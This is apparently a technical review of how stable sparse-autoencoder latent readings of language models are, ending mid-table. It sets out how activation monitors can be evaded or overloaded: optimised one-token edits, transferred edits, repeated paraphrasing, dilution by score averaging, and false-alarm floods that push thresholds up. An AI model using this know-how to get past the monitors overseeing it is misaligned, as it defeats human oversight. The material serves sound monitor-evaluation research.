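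They also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents for the two ends of one line. When h moves from one end to the other, one latent leaves the active set and its opposite enters, which counts as two changes. An evaluator can keep such latents in the SAE and report the overlap both with and without them.

We can estimate the expected overlap between unrelated texts from how often each latent is active. If latent i is active on a fraction f_i of inputs, two independent texts share Σ f_i² active latents on average, out of an average of Σ f_i active in each text. Because the frequencies are squared, a few frequent latents can account for most of the overlap. Ten latents that are each active on 40% of inputs contribute 1.6 shared latents on average, while 10,000 latents that are each active on 0.1% contribute only 0.01.

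Combining tokens also raises the overlap expected by chance. If every latent in a dictionary is active on 1% of tokens, independently, two unrelated 100-token texts will have a Jaccard index of about 0.46, compared with 0.005 for two single tokens. Bolik and colleagues avoid this when they group texts by topic. They match each token in one text with the token in the other that has the most active latents in common with it, then average the number shared. That average grows with the number of latents active per token, so it isn't comparable between SAEs.

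Karne measured floors for Gemma 3 27B using the latents active on the final token of each of 300 sentences. Each floor is a Jaccard index averaged over all 62 layers.

| Texts compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| The same text twice | 1.00 |
| A Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script | 0.73 |
| An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| A Serbian sentence and its Russian translation | 0.50 |
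| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it | 0.39 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

Converting Serbian from one script to the other lowers the index to 0.73, even though the words stay the same. The 0.63 for English paraphrases looks less alarming when compared with 0.73 instead of 1, although the script change also gives the model entirely different tokens. The floor of 0.13 is well above zero, even though only about 10 to 20 of the 16,384 latents are in each active set. One likely reason is that most of the sentences end with a full stop, which makes their final tokens similar even when their subjects differ.

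The adjusted score depends on the choice of ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, the score for English and Russian is (0.39 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13), or 0.30, which measures the total change in the active set. With the English paraphrases as the ceiling, it is 0.52, which measures how much the change of language adds to the effect of rewording. Either ceiling is reasonable if the evaluator states which one applies.

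A single floor doesn't suit every text. Karne matched each sentence with an unrelated one of nearly the same length. In September 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team reported preliminary results that support matching for position as well. The active latents on English paragraphs and their French translations usually overlapped more in the last sentences than in the first. For unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was higher in the first sentences. The team attributes this to the model building a fuller representation as it processes more text. A floor measured on opening sentences would then be too high for the end of a document, and would understate how well the dictionary distinguishes texts there.

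The meaning of top-10 overlap also depends on how many latents are active, because the ten strongest make up two thirds of an active set of 15 but only a tenth of a set of 100. If an SAE has only six active latents on a text, two identical sets score only 0.6 when the evaluator divides by ten. Comparing whole active sets avoids these problems but includes the weakest latents, which Huang and colleagues found to be the least stable. Reporting the overlap at several values of k, each with its own floor, gives a fairer comparison than a single k.

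Some statistics have a built-in chance baseline, such as adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Bolik and colleagues grouped nouns by the Jaccard index of their latents and used this measure to compare the groups with human categories such as birds. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer scored 0.30, compared with 0.43 when they grouped the nouns by the cosine similarity of the activations h. For Gemma 3 27B, the latents did slightly better, at 0.44 against 0.40. The active set may therefore lose some category information in certain models, either because the SAE misses it or because a set leaves out how strong each latent is.

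### What an adjective does to the list

In the same study, from August 2026, adding an adjective such as "yellow" to a noun such as "shovel" turned off many of the noun's latents. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences, each starting with a noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives, mostly describing properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and compared the latents active on the noun itself. Their lost-latent rate is the share of latents active on the bare noun that are inactive when the adjectives are added. Newly active latents don't affect this rate.

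The typical loss of 20% to 60% held across Gemma 3, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models. With one adjective, the loss was smaller in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deep ones. Using five adjectives instead of one increased the loss by roughly 20 percentage points, and the first adjective usually caused the largest single loss.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the lost latents represent. A latent for "a noun directly after 'a'" ought to turn off when an adjective comes between the two words. A latent for metal tools should turn off for a plastic shovel but stay on for a yellow one. Bolik and colleagues scored the labels of the lost latents and found them slightly less accurate than those of the latents that stayed, with overlapping error bars. These scores don't measure how many of the losses contradict the latents' labels.

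Under ideal conditions, SAEs can add latents for a new property without losing the old ones. The researchers trained some SAEs on artificial activations, made by adding up known directions, and compared the latents active for two directions combined to those active for each alone. In sufficiently wide dictionaries, the sets mostly matched. But a language model processes the words in "yellow shovel" together over many layers, rather than adding a vector for "yellow" to its activation for "shovel", so part of the change probably occurs in the model before the SAE is involved.

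Two further checks partly support this. First, the researchers applied each layer's SAE to the activations of earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun, so the model may have represented the property and then stopped representing it. However, an SAE can behave unpredictably on layers it wasn't trained on. Second, among the lost latents that had been active earlier, about 80% of the scores on the noun were near zero rather than clearly negative. For these SAEs, "near zero" means between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's threshold, so a latent that narrowly missed the threshold is grouped with one that has no evidence left.

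Neither of the two SAE faults the study considers explains the whole effect. The first is interference, in which a new direction happens to lower the scores of unrelated latents. Adding random combinations of decoder directions to h produced similar losses in some layers but didn't reproduce the increase in losses with depth. Those combinations had the same length as h, so they may have disturbed the activations more than an adjective does. The second is feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one. The Gemma SAEs use a training method designed to reduce absorption, but the overall pattern of losses was similar in the other SAEs.

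The study also lacks the comparisons that would show how bad a 50% loss is. Replacing "shovel" with an unrelated noun would show the loss from a complete change of subject. Inserting a word that adds no property, as in "This is a, well, shovel", would show the loss from moving the noun along by a few tokens. If that shift alone caused a 40% loss, the adjective itself would explain little of the 50%. The loss on Karne's English paraphrases was about 23%, so one adjective in a deep layer seems to remove about twice as many latents as rewording a whole sentence. This ratio is only approximate because the two studies used different sparsity levels and token positions.

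If a latent is active on "gun" but inactive on "rusty gun", a monitor that relies on it will miss the second text, whether the model or the dictionary caused the loss. Checking several layers might recover some of the lost latents, but it would also raise the baseline overlap between unrelated texts.

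## Searching for the worst one-token change

Li and colleagues looked for the worst case, which averages over ordinary rewordings don't show, by searching for the one-token change that moves the SAE reading of a short text furthest. They released the study in May 2025 with two language models and two datasets, extended it in January 2026, and published it that March at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They conclude that SAE readings are fragile and, without further processing, might be ill-suited to monitoring models.

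### The eight scenarios

Write x₁ for the original text, x₂ for an unrelated text, and x′ for a copy of x₁ with one token changed. The untargeted problem is to move the latents as far as possible from the original's:

maximise d_z(x₁, x′) subject to d_x(x₁, x′) ≤ 1.

The targeted problem is to bring them as close as possible to the latents of the unrelated text:

minimise d_z(x′, x₂) subject to d_x(x₁, x′) ≤ 1.

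If x′ still means roughly what x₁ did, as Li and colleagues assume, these problems match the two ways a reading can fail.

They pose each problem at two levels. At the population level, d_z is one minus the overlap between the two lists of strongest latents. At the individual level, the aim is to switch a single latent on or off, and they picked five latents per text for this. The edit either replaces a token or appends one as a suffix. Two goals, two levels and two kinds of edit make eight scenarios. The choice of the five latents depends on the goal:

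| Goal | Latents to switch on | Latents to switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Weakest on the original | Strongest on the original |
| Targeted | Strong on the target text, inactive on the original | Strong on the original, inactive on the target text |

### Models, texts and the point of reading

The revised study uses JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a TopK SAE for Llama 3 8B. The SAEs have between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. The main results come from one middle or late layer in each model, such as layer 30 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

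Each of the four datasets pairs original texts of one kind with target texts of another: business headlines with sports headlines, positive film reviews with negative ones, harmful requests with harmless prompts, and sentences about art and the humanities with sentences about science and technology. For every combination of dataset, model and SAE, Li and colleagues selected 200 pairs whose overlap began below 0.30, or 0.35 for the smaller Gemma model. The low starting overlap leaves room for a targeted edit to raise it. Because this selection gives each dictionary its own set of texts, small differences between dictionaries could come from the texts.

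They read the latents at the end of the appended prompt, "The previous sentence is about". The activations at the end of a text partly encode the model's prediction of the next token, and the prompt is meant to draw out what the text is about instead. Since every text ends with the same words, a change in the latents can't come from a different final word. However, some latents probably respond to the prompt itself and appear on the list whatever the text.

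At each position, the search uses gradients to shortlist tokens, scores a sample of them on the actual metric, and repeats from the best one found.

### What one token can do

In the revised study's main setting (Gemma 2 9B with the larger dictionary), one token cut the overlap with the original to roughly 20–30%. A targeted token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. More than 60% of the selected latents could be switched individually, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off.

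The first version of the study gives separate figures for each scenario, measured on 300 news headlines. In the table below, the first two rows show relative changes in overlap, and the others show success rates.

| Aim of the edit | Llama 3 8B, suffix | Llama 3 8B, replacement | Gemma 2 9B, suffix | Gemma 2 9B, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the overlap with the original | −82.4% | −77.8% | −85.5% | −73.6% |
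| Raise the overlap with the target | +64.5% | +26.3% | +56.2% | +24.8% |
| Switch on the weakest latents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Switch off the strongest latents | 24.0% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 29.3% |
| Switch on latents found in the target | 60.4% | 57.3% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| Switch off latents absent from the target | 95.4% | 88.1% | 83.8% | 92.2% |

Disrupting a list is easier than steering it because, according to Li and colleagues, suppressing dominant latents takes less precision than activating specific new ones. The kind of edit matters much more for steering than for disruption, and when steering, a suffix raised the overlap with the target more than twice as much as a replacement did. This may be because a suffix comes directly before the summary prompt, while most replaced tokens are further away.

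No edit switched on any of the weakest latents. Li and colleagues think that these are mostly dead latents, which never activate on any text, but the way they were selected could also explain the result. Nearly every latent is at exactly zero on a given text, so the five "weakest" are either an arbitrary pick from many thousands or the ones with the lowest raw scores. Either way, they are unlikely to include one that a one-token change could switch on. The latents found in the target are a better test because they are known to activate on some text. The search switched on about 60% of them.

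The two rows on switching latents off are harder to reconcile. The search switched off 84% to 95% of the latents that were absent from the target, but only 24% to 29% of the strongest latents. Li and colleagues suggest that the second, untargeted selection includes latents that are almost always active. These could include latents that respond to the summary prompt, which stays in place however the headline is edited. The targeted selection excludes them because it requires latents to be inactive on the target. If the search switched off 90% of the latents specific to a text and none of the others, the 24% to 29% result would mean that only about three in ten of the strongest latents are specific to the text.

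The 90% figure therefore applies to latents that distinguish one text from another, which are the ones a reader of the list cares about. It doesn't mean that an attacker can switch off 90% of the latents at the top of the list.

Li and colleagues also tested latents with clear labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. They took the sentences that most strongly activate each latent and measured the SAE's activations at the activating word, without the summary prompt. In all six cases printed in the paper's first version, changing one token other than the activating word switched the latent off. These examples illustrate successful edits, so they don't give a success rate.

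### Other layers and other models

The first version repeats the population-level test at several depths, using the sentences about art and science. The targeted edits in this test appended three tokens, a larger budget than the headline edits had, while the untargeted edits still appended one. The table shows the average overlap in percent. Its last column gives the share of the remaining gap that the targeted edit closed, (after − before)/(100 − before).

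| Model and layer | With the original, after an untargeted edit | With the target, before | With the target, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 10 | 18.3 | 41.7 | 57.9 | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B, 20 | 10.9 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B, 30 | 6.8 | 21.4 | 51.8 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 10 | 21.7 | 47.2 | 64.8 | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 17.0 | 36.1 | 57.9 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 30 | 14.5 | 30.1 | 50.8 | 30% |
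| Gemma 2 9B, 40 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 39.1 | 28% |

Measured by the gap closed, targeted edits get stronger with depth in Llama and slightly weaker in Gemma. Li and colleagues read the results as a slight weakening with depth because the edits reach a lower overlap in later layers, but unrelated texts also start with less overlap there. The pairs' average starting overlap was above the later study's limit of 0.30 at most layers, so they can't all have met that limit, and the gains don't depend on selecting pairs with unusually low overlap.

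After an untargeted edit, a sentence shares less than half as many strong latents with its original as it shared with an unrelated sentence before the edit. A change of topic alone would not explain this, because sentences on different topics still share some strong latents. The appended token must also suppress many of these shared latents. It may disrupt how the model processes the summary prompt, in which case the new list of strong latents would partly reflect that disruption rather than a different topic.

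To test transfer, Li and colleagues applied edits found on one model to the other. Untargeted replacements found on Llama lowered the overlap by 84.6% on Llama and by 44.3% on Gemma. Those found on Gemma lowered it by 79.8% on Gemma and by 40.9% on Llama. The edits therefore keep about half their effect when the attacker has never had access to the model or dictionary in use.

Targeted suffixes kept about two thirds of their effect, raising the overlap with the target by 49.2% instead of 74.5% in one direction and by 46.1% instead of 68.8% in the other. This could mean that the two models share a weakness, or that the appended words are related to the target's subject and both models understand them. In the second case, the overlap should rise.

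### Synonyms and the two metrics

The synonym test provides a comparison with edits that nobody optimised. Li and colleagues ran it only for the untargeted goal.

| Model and dictionary size | Overlap with the original | Weakest latents switched on | Strongest latents switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16k | 73.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65k | 70.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16k | 71.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
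| Gemma 2 9B, 131k | 68.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131k | 66.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The same synonyms remove about three in ten latents from the list but switch none of the selected latents. A researcher could argue that readings are fragile by citing the first result, or that they are stable by citing the second.

The zeros for the weakest latents don't help us assess synonyms, because the full search also scored zero on them. The zeros for the strongest latents are informative because, on news headlines, the full search could switch off about a quarter of those latents, while synonyms switched off fewer than one in 2,000 (the reported 0.0% is rounded).

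Most of the contrast probably comes from the difference between strong and weak latents. In a list of 20 latents, if the five strongest always stay and each of the other 15 stays 60% of the time, the average overlap is (5 + 9)/20, or 70%, but a test of only the five strongest shows no change.

The eight margin groups that Huang and colleagues compared in GPT-2 follow this kind of pattern. The latents with the largest margins ranked 10th of 128 on average and almost never dropped out. In the group that ranked 56th on average, 44.7% dropped out. Across all eight groups, an average of 51% dropped out, so an evaluator using the same paraphrases could report a loss of 51% or 0.6%, depending on which latents they follow.

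The two metrics also count different events. A latent leaves the list when enough others outrank it, even if it remains active. This difference probably affects the results for searched edits too. On headlines, a one-token change removed about 80% of the list, but even a search aimed at the strongest latents could switch off only about a quarter of them.

A less reassuring explanation is that some of the strongest latents respond to the summary prompt. Such latents would survive every synonym, but also a complete change of topic, so their stability is no evidence about the reading. This could be checked by running the synonym test on latents that are active on the original and inactive on the target, the group that the search switched off most easily. The synonym test covers only the untargeted goal, so there is no baseline from ordinary edits for the finding of about 90%.

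### Are readings fragile?

Edits found by search are evidence of fragility only if they preserve the meaning, and not all the published examples do. Swapping "sales" for "defenses", for example, changes the meaning. Adding "hopefully" to the end of "California Official Rules on Gay Marriage" does not change the topic, but it raised the overlap with an unrelated headline from 0.27 to 0.62. Adding the Korean word for "beginning" to "Peru Rebel Chief Scores Publicity Coup in Court" cut the overlap with the original to 0.14. A reader would still say the headline is about a Peruvian rebel, although a model could reasonably represent the change of language.

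Nobody has reported what share of the edits resemble "hopefully" and what share resemble "defenses", which is the main gap in the study. Raters who had not seen the latents could estimate both shares from a few hundred edits.

The linear probes give indirect evidence. Each recognised at least 90% of the original texts, and Li and colleagues then ran it on 600 edited ones. The table gives the rise in the rate of false negatives, in percentage points:

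| Model | Harmful requests | News headlines | Film reviews | Art and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +2.3 | +1.8 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 0.0 |

A rise of one or two points could be sampling error. Film reviews had the largest rise in all three models, which is consistent with one word being able to decide whether a short review is positive. The broad category therefore usually survives the edit. The model's own summaries mostly agree, but in one of the two pairs printed in the first version, the summary of the edited text covers the appended words and omits the original sentence, so a change in the SAE's interpretation of that text would have been correct.

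Comparing the probes with the overlap also tests the activations less strictly than the SAE. A probe only has to get one yes-or-no answer right, while the overlap falls whenever any latent on the list changes. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of classifier on the latents. Mei and Ma did this for harmful and benign prompts, using ordinary edits rather than edits found by search. They trained one classifier on latents from Gemma 3 4B and another on latents from Llama 3.1 8B, froze both, and counted how often an edit changed the decision.

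| Edit | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Extra punctuation | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Distracting instruction | 5.6% | 9.5% |

In the main experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence left half as much overlap between the active sets as substituting a word did, but it changed only about two more decisions per hundred. The classifiers combine 415 and 862 latents, so many changes cancel out or fall on latents with little weight. A large change in the list of active latents can therefore have little effect on a monitor that uses many of them. The classifiers were stable but not good, as they missed 23% and 33% of harmful prompts before any edit. Their stability has not been tested against edits found by search.

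### How much of the effect comes from the search

Synonyms are a demanding comparison because they preserve the meaning. An appended Korean word or a stray "demonic" in the middle of a headline differs from a synonym both because the search selected it and because it is out of place. A random token would also be out of place, so comparing against one would separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

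The transferred edits can partly stand in for random tokens, because the search that chose them did not use the model they were tested on. The irrelevant sentences and wrappers in Mei and Ma's work are another rough guide. Their Jaccard index of about 0.38 corresponds to an overlap of about 55% for sets of equal size.

| Edit | Overlap left with the original |
|---|---|
| One synonym | 66% to 73% |
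| Irrelevant sentence or wrapper | About 55% |
| One token found on the other model | 55% to 59% |
| One token found on the same model | 11% to 20% |

These figures come from different texts, dictionaries and reading positions, so only the large differences are informative. An out-of-place edit not fitted to the model seems to remove a little under half of the list, and fitting it to the model removes most of the rest. The search therefore contributes a lot, but less than a drop from 100% to 15% suggests. A random token might also do less damage than a transferred one, because the transferred token may still exploit something the two models share.

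Even the synonym figure lacks a suitable ceiling. Mei and Ma found that extra punctuation disturbed the active set more than word substitutions did. If an added comma also removed 20% or 30% of the list in Li and colleagues' setting, the synonym result would mainly reflect how easily weak latents change after any edit.

### The average position and the best one

The revised study averages each result over n + 1 positions (the n tokens of the text and one suffix position). If o_j is the overlap left after the best edit found at position j, the study reports the mean of the o_j, but an attacker who can choose the position gets the minimum. For a text with values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, the study would report 0.25, while the attacker would achieve 0.10.

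For success rates the gap can be much wider. Suppose that every headline has seven tokens and that editing either of two of them switches off a given latent. The average success rate is 29%, but an attacker who picks the position always succeeds. If instead every position works on the same 29% of headlines and none works on the rest, the average and the attacker's success rate are both 29%. An average of 29% is compatible with a worst case anywhere from 29% to 100%. Reporting both the mean and the result at the best position for each text would remove this ambiguity. The small standard deviations in the study don't resolve it, because they describe how much the results vary when the search is rerun.

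Averaging over edits understates the attack's strength for someone who may change any token, but it can overstate it for someone who must preserve the meaning. In "Federated sales decline in August", the most effective position could well be "sales", where an edit changes the news. The average mixes such edits with ones that preserve the meaning, such as replacing "in" with "during". When the meaning must be preserved, the relevant quantity is the best result among the edits that do so. A real user would also need the edited text to still serve its purpose.

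### What remains of the conclusion

Li and colleagues write that their results are not a verdict against SAEs. They call for methods that remove noise from the latents and isolate the reliable signals, and they suggest that their search could help find and discard unreliable interpretations. They also expect similar weaknesses in transcoders and crosscoders, two related kinds of dictionary, but did not test either kind.

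The best-supported part of their conclusion comes from the synonyms, which needed no search and mostly preserve the meaning. Swapping one word for a synonym changes about three in ten of the strongest latents, so an auditor shouldn't attach much importance to whether a particular latent appears far down the list. The search also showed that someone with the model and SAE weights can usually find a token that replaces most of the list, and this held for every model and layer tested. How often such a token preserves the meaning is still unknown. The evidence against relying on a single very strong latent is weaker, since synonyms left those latents on and the search usually failed to switch them off, at least at the average position.

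The proposal to remove noise has some support for ordinary edits. Mei and Ma selected latents that moved in the same direction under several edits of one type. On new edits of that type, these latents moved in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random latents from the same candidate pool. A monitor could learn to correct for such movements. A searched token might not follow the same pattern, so anyone who adopts such a correction would have to rerun the search against the corrected reading.

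## When the adversary is the user

The one-token search assumes an adversary who has the weights of both the model and the SAE. The user of a deployed model usually has neither and controls only the text that goes into the model. This user gains if a monitor misreads the text, but still needs the model to do what the text asks. The search does not include this constraint, and an edit that hides a request from the monitor is useless to the user if the model can no longer follow the request.

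Li and colleagues replaced "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request for a tutorial on how to commit insider trading. This raised the overlap between the request's interpretation and that of a question about analog watches from 28.7% to 57.9%. But the edit also removed the request's verb, and the model might have answered with an essay on cryptocurrency. They used probes and summaries to test whether the topic survived such edits, but did not test whether the model would still give users what they had originally requested.

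### Joint success

The metric that fits this user is joint success, the share of changed inputs on which the reading changes and the request still works. Write F for the event that the monitor's reading changes in the user's favour and U for the event that the request still works. Then

joint success = P(F and U) = P(F) · P(U | F).

If the reading changes on 90% of the modified inputs, and 40% of those inputs preserve the user's request, the user achieves both on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of modified inputs. Reporting only the 90% would overstate the user's success rate by a factor of 2.5.

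The request's survival rate has to be measured on the inputs where the reading changed, because edits that disturb the latents most may also do the most damage to the request. If the reading changes on half of the inputs, and the request survives on 40% of those and 90% of the rest, then the attack succeeds at both on 20% of inputs. Multiplying the 50% change rate by the overall survival rate of 65% would overstate this as 32.5%.

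When nearly every edit changes the reading, joint success depends almost entirely on survival. If P(F) is 90%, the joint success rate lies between the overall survival rate and 10 points below it. Li and colleagues' search switched off about 90% of the latents specific to a text, so for a monitor that relied on one such latent, the missing survival rate would determine joint success to within about 10 points.

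A request can "work" to varying degrees. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit standard for success in its tests of Anthropic's monitors for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had to get answers to eight questions. An answer counted only if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it succeeded on more than five questions.

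The same study measured how much getting past a monitor can reduce a model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, both of which had worked against an earlier system. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model kept about 15% of its above-chance accuracy under the first attack and 49% under the second. An evaluator who checked only whether the model could still answer any questions correctly would treat the two attacks as far more alike than they are.

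In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite requests for help with cyberattacks, and used an automated grader to check that the responses to the rewritten prompts were still harmful. The probe they selected for further study missed 42.5% of the rewritten prompts that passed this check, compared with 8.6% of ordinary short attack prompts. The 42.5% is P(F | U), the miss rate among requests that still work. If only half of all rewritten prompts had passed the check, joint success would have been about 21%.

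### Choosing where to edit

Ignoring the request overstates this user's power, but averaging over positions understates it, because the user needs only one position that works.

Suppose a request has seven tokens, editing any of the first six switches off the latent, and only edits to the sixth or seventh preserve the request. Averaged over positions, the latent-only success rate is 6/7, or 86%. The joint success rate is 1/7, or 14%, because only editing the sixth token both switches off the latent and preserves the request. A user who knows this can edit the sixth token and always succeed.

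A security test should therefore report the share of requests for which at least one permitted edit changes the reading and leaves the request working. That share can't be calculated from either average. If the edits at all six positions that switched off the latent had also ruined the request, the latent-only rate would still have been 86%, but the user would always have failed.

### What the user can see

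How easily a user finds that sixth position depends on access. Someone with full access can try every edit in private and submit only the one that works, so the provider never sees the failures. Such access is less common than it may seem, because a user who runs an open model at home has no monitor to evade. The realistic case is a provider that hosts a public model and monitors it with a public dictionary, since the user can download both.

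A user with access to a similar public model can search for an edit there and hope that it transfers. A user with access to outputs alone learns one bit per attempt if the monitor blocks answers, and nothing at the time if it silently sends transcripts to a reviewer.

The published figures measure different things at each level:

| Access | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the model and SAE | One token switches over 60% of selected latents, and about 90% when switching off | Reading only |
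| Weights of the model | Median jailbreak success of 55.0% for one attack and 19.35% for another | Output only |
| A different public model | One-token edits keep about half to two thirds of their effect on the list of strongest latents | Reading only |
| A different public model | Median jailbreak success of 8.75% and 15.25% for the same two attacks | Output only |
| Outputs alone | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, against a probe combined with a classifier | Both |
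| No access to the probe | 42.5% of reworded requests missed | Reading, among requests that still work |

The jailbreak figures come from Saiyed and colleagues and concern models without an SAE inserted. They matter here because a user whose request the model would normally refuse has to get past both the model and the monitor. The first attack's success rate fell by more than four fifths when the attacker lacked access to the exact model, a much steeper drop than in the row on readings. If that holds more widely, a user without the weights may find it harder to get an answer than to disturb the reading.

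No row reports joint success against a monitor built on a dictionary. The closest figure, one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, comes from a system without such a monitor. Because that figure rests on a single event, its 95% interval is wide, running from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. This range includes the 0.019 that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their previous generation of monitors.

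### Repeated attempts

A drop rate that is tolerable in ordinary use can be a serious weakness if someone may keep trying. Suppose a latent drops out on 8% of paraphrases, close to the 7.3% that Karne found for selected latents in a late layer. If n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.08)ⁿ,

which is 57% for ten attempts and 81% for twenty. If the request works on only 90% of the paraphrases that cause a drop, the rate per attempt is 7.2%, and ten attempts succeed 53% of the time.

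Real attempts are correlated because they are versions of the same request. Some requests activate the latent so strongly that no ordinary paraphrase turns it off, while others barely activate it. Suppose half of all requests have a drop rate of 1% and the other half 15%. The average is still 8%, but ten attempts now succeed on 45% of requests and twenty on 57%. In the extreme case, every paraphrase of 8% of requests succeeds and no paraphrase of the others does, so extra attempts add nothing. Such variation always lowers the success rate of repeated attempts below the figure for independent ones, because each increase in the drop rate adds less to the chance of success than the one before.

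Learning has the opposite effect, because a user who can see which attempts failed can try different wordings or refine one that nearly worked. Later attempts may therefore have a better chance than 8%, though how much better is unclear. Kramár and colleagues first built a test in which the attacking model revised its prompts after hearing whether they had succeeded, and found it not significantly better than a single rewrite. But experts working outside Anthropic's bounty programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks that worked across the target questions on one of the systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. Participants in the programme had found none that answered all eight questions in full detail.

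A successful attack can also work on later requests. The red-teamer who found the one vulnerability in the final system needed about 30 hours, but an attacker who finds a wording that works on most questions in a domain can reuse it. The success rate per attempt therefore reflects how hard it is to succeed the first time, but is a poor guide to the harm that follows.

A provider can limit repeated attempts by counting failures. If each independent attempt has an 8% chance of success and the provider closes an account after three detected attempts, the user has only a 22% chance of succeeding before the account closes. This doesn't stop someone with full access, who can make the failed attempts offline.

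Measuring repeated attempts directly is safer than extrapolating from an average. An evaluator can write many paraphrases of each request and report the share of requests on which at least one succeeds, for several numbers of attempts. Li and colleagues' synonym test has the right form, with 50 versions of each text, but it reports only averages. For the strongest latents, the average success rate is below 0.05%, so at most 50 × 0.05%, or 2.5%, of text-latent pairs could include a success, even if no two successes fell on the same pair. This is good evidence that synonyms alone rarely switch off a very strong latent, even over repeated attempts, although some of those latents may respond to the study's summary prompt rather than to the text.

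### Causing false alarms

Some users might want the monitor to raise alarms on harmless text, perhaps to overload reviewers, discredit the monitor, or get someone else's document flagged. In that case, intrusions matter more than drops. The request also no longer has to work, which removes the constraint that made joint success lower than the latent-only rate.

Users can often flood a monitor with flags without exploiting a flaw in the dictionary, since anyone can write openly about a forbidden subject. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, or 500. A group whose messages trigger a flag 60% of the time could double the reviewers' workload with about 830 messages a day. Better latents wouldn't prevent this, but limits on each account might.

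The robustness of the reading matters when the text has to look harmless, for example in a document that another person will submit. It can be measured by the share of harmless-looking changes that switch on a monitored latent. Li and colleagues' search switched on about 60% of latents chosen because they were active on an unrelated text, but the search had full access and its output did not have to look normal.

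False alarms can also lead to missed attacks. Developers set a monitor's threshold by weighing the two kinds of error, and Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack. Under such a rule, a wave of false alarms can lead a developer to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through. An evaluation of attacks that aim to cause one kind of error should therefore hold the threshold fixed and report both error rates.

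### One position, the whole text or many latents

A monitor that reads a single token position gives the user one activation vector to change. Most of the SAE results in the one-token study come from this setting. Deployed monitors usually score every token and then combine the scores, and the combination method affects the two goals differently.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on prompts that mostly consisted of harmless code. Their ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained the probes in the table only on shorter text and also chose each threshold on short prompts.

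| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average that favours relevant tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a long text dilutes a short request, which helps a user hide it from the monitor. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a single odd token can then raise an alarm, and this is more likely in a long text. The second and third rows use the same trained probe, so their results differ only because the scores are combined differently.

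Averaging scores over a short window is a compromise between using the highest single-token score and averaging over the whole text, which is why Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens. If one token scores 20 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −0.6 and the probe raises no alarm, though the highest score alone would have triggered one. To hide a request, a user would have to lower the scores over every stretch that contains incriminating content.

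Pooling protects less than this arithmetic suggests, because changing a token also affects the activations of every token after it. In the one-token study, most of the edits were some distance from the position where the researchers read the latents, but the edits still replaced much of the list. The turn-averaged SAE from Anthropic's fellows is also exposed to these indirect effects. In a turn of 200 tokens, a change to one token's vector directly moves the average by only 1/200 as much, but the effects on later tokens add to this. Nobody has published a test of the one-token search against a dictionary of this kind.

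Ordinary edits changed few of the decisions made by Mei and Ma's classifiers, which combine many latents, partly because many of the effects on individual latents cancel out. A user with full access can search for edits that lower the classifier's total score, and the effects of those edits add up instead. Stability under ordinary edits is therefore weak evidence that a combined score will withstand this user.

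Combining monitors that fail on different inputs is more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement on attempted attacks between the scores of their probe and a separate language-model classifier than between the scores of two such classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. If two monitors each missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both if their misses were independent, but 10% would if they missed the same attacks.

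### What developers rely on

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described monitors that read a model's activations while people use it, but the tools they named were not sparse dictionaries.

| Tool | Sparse dictionary? | Described use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a classifier, Anthropic | No | Screening conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
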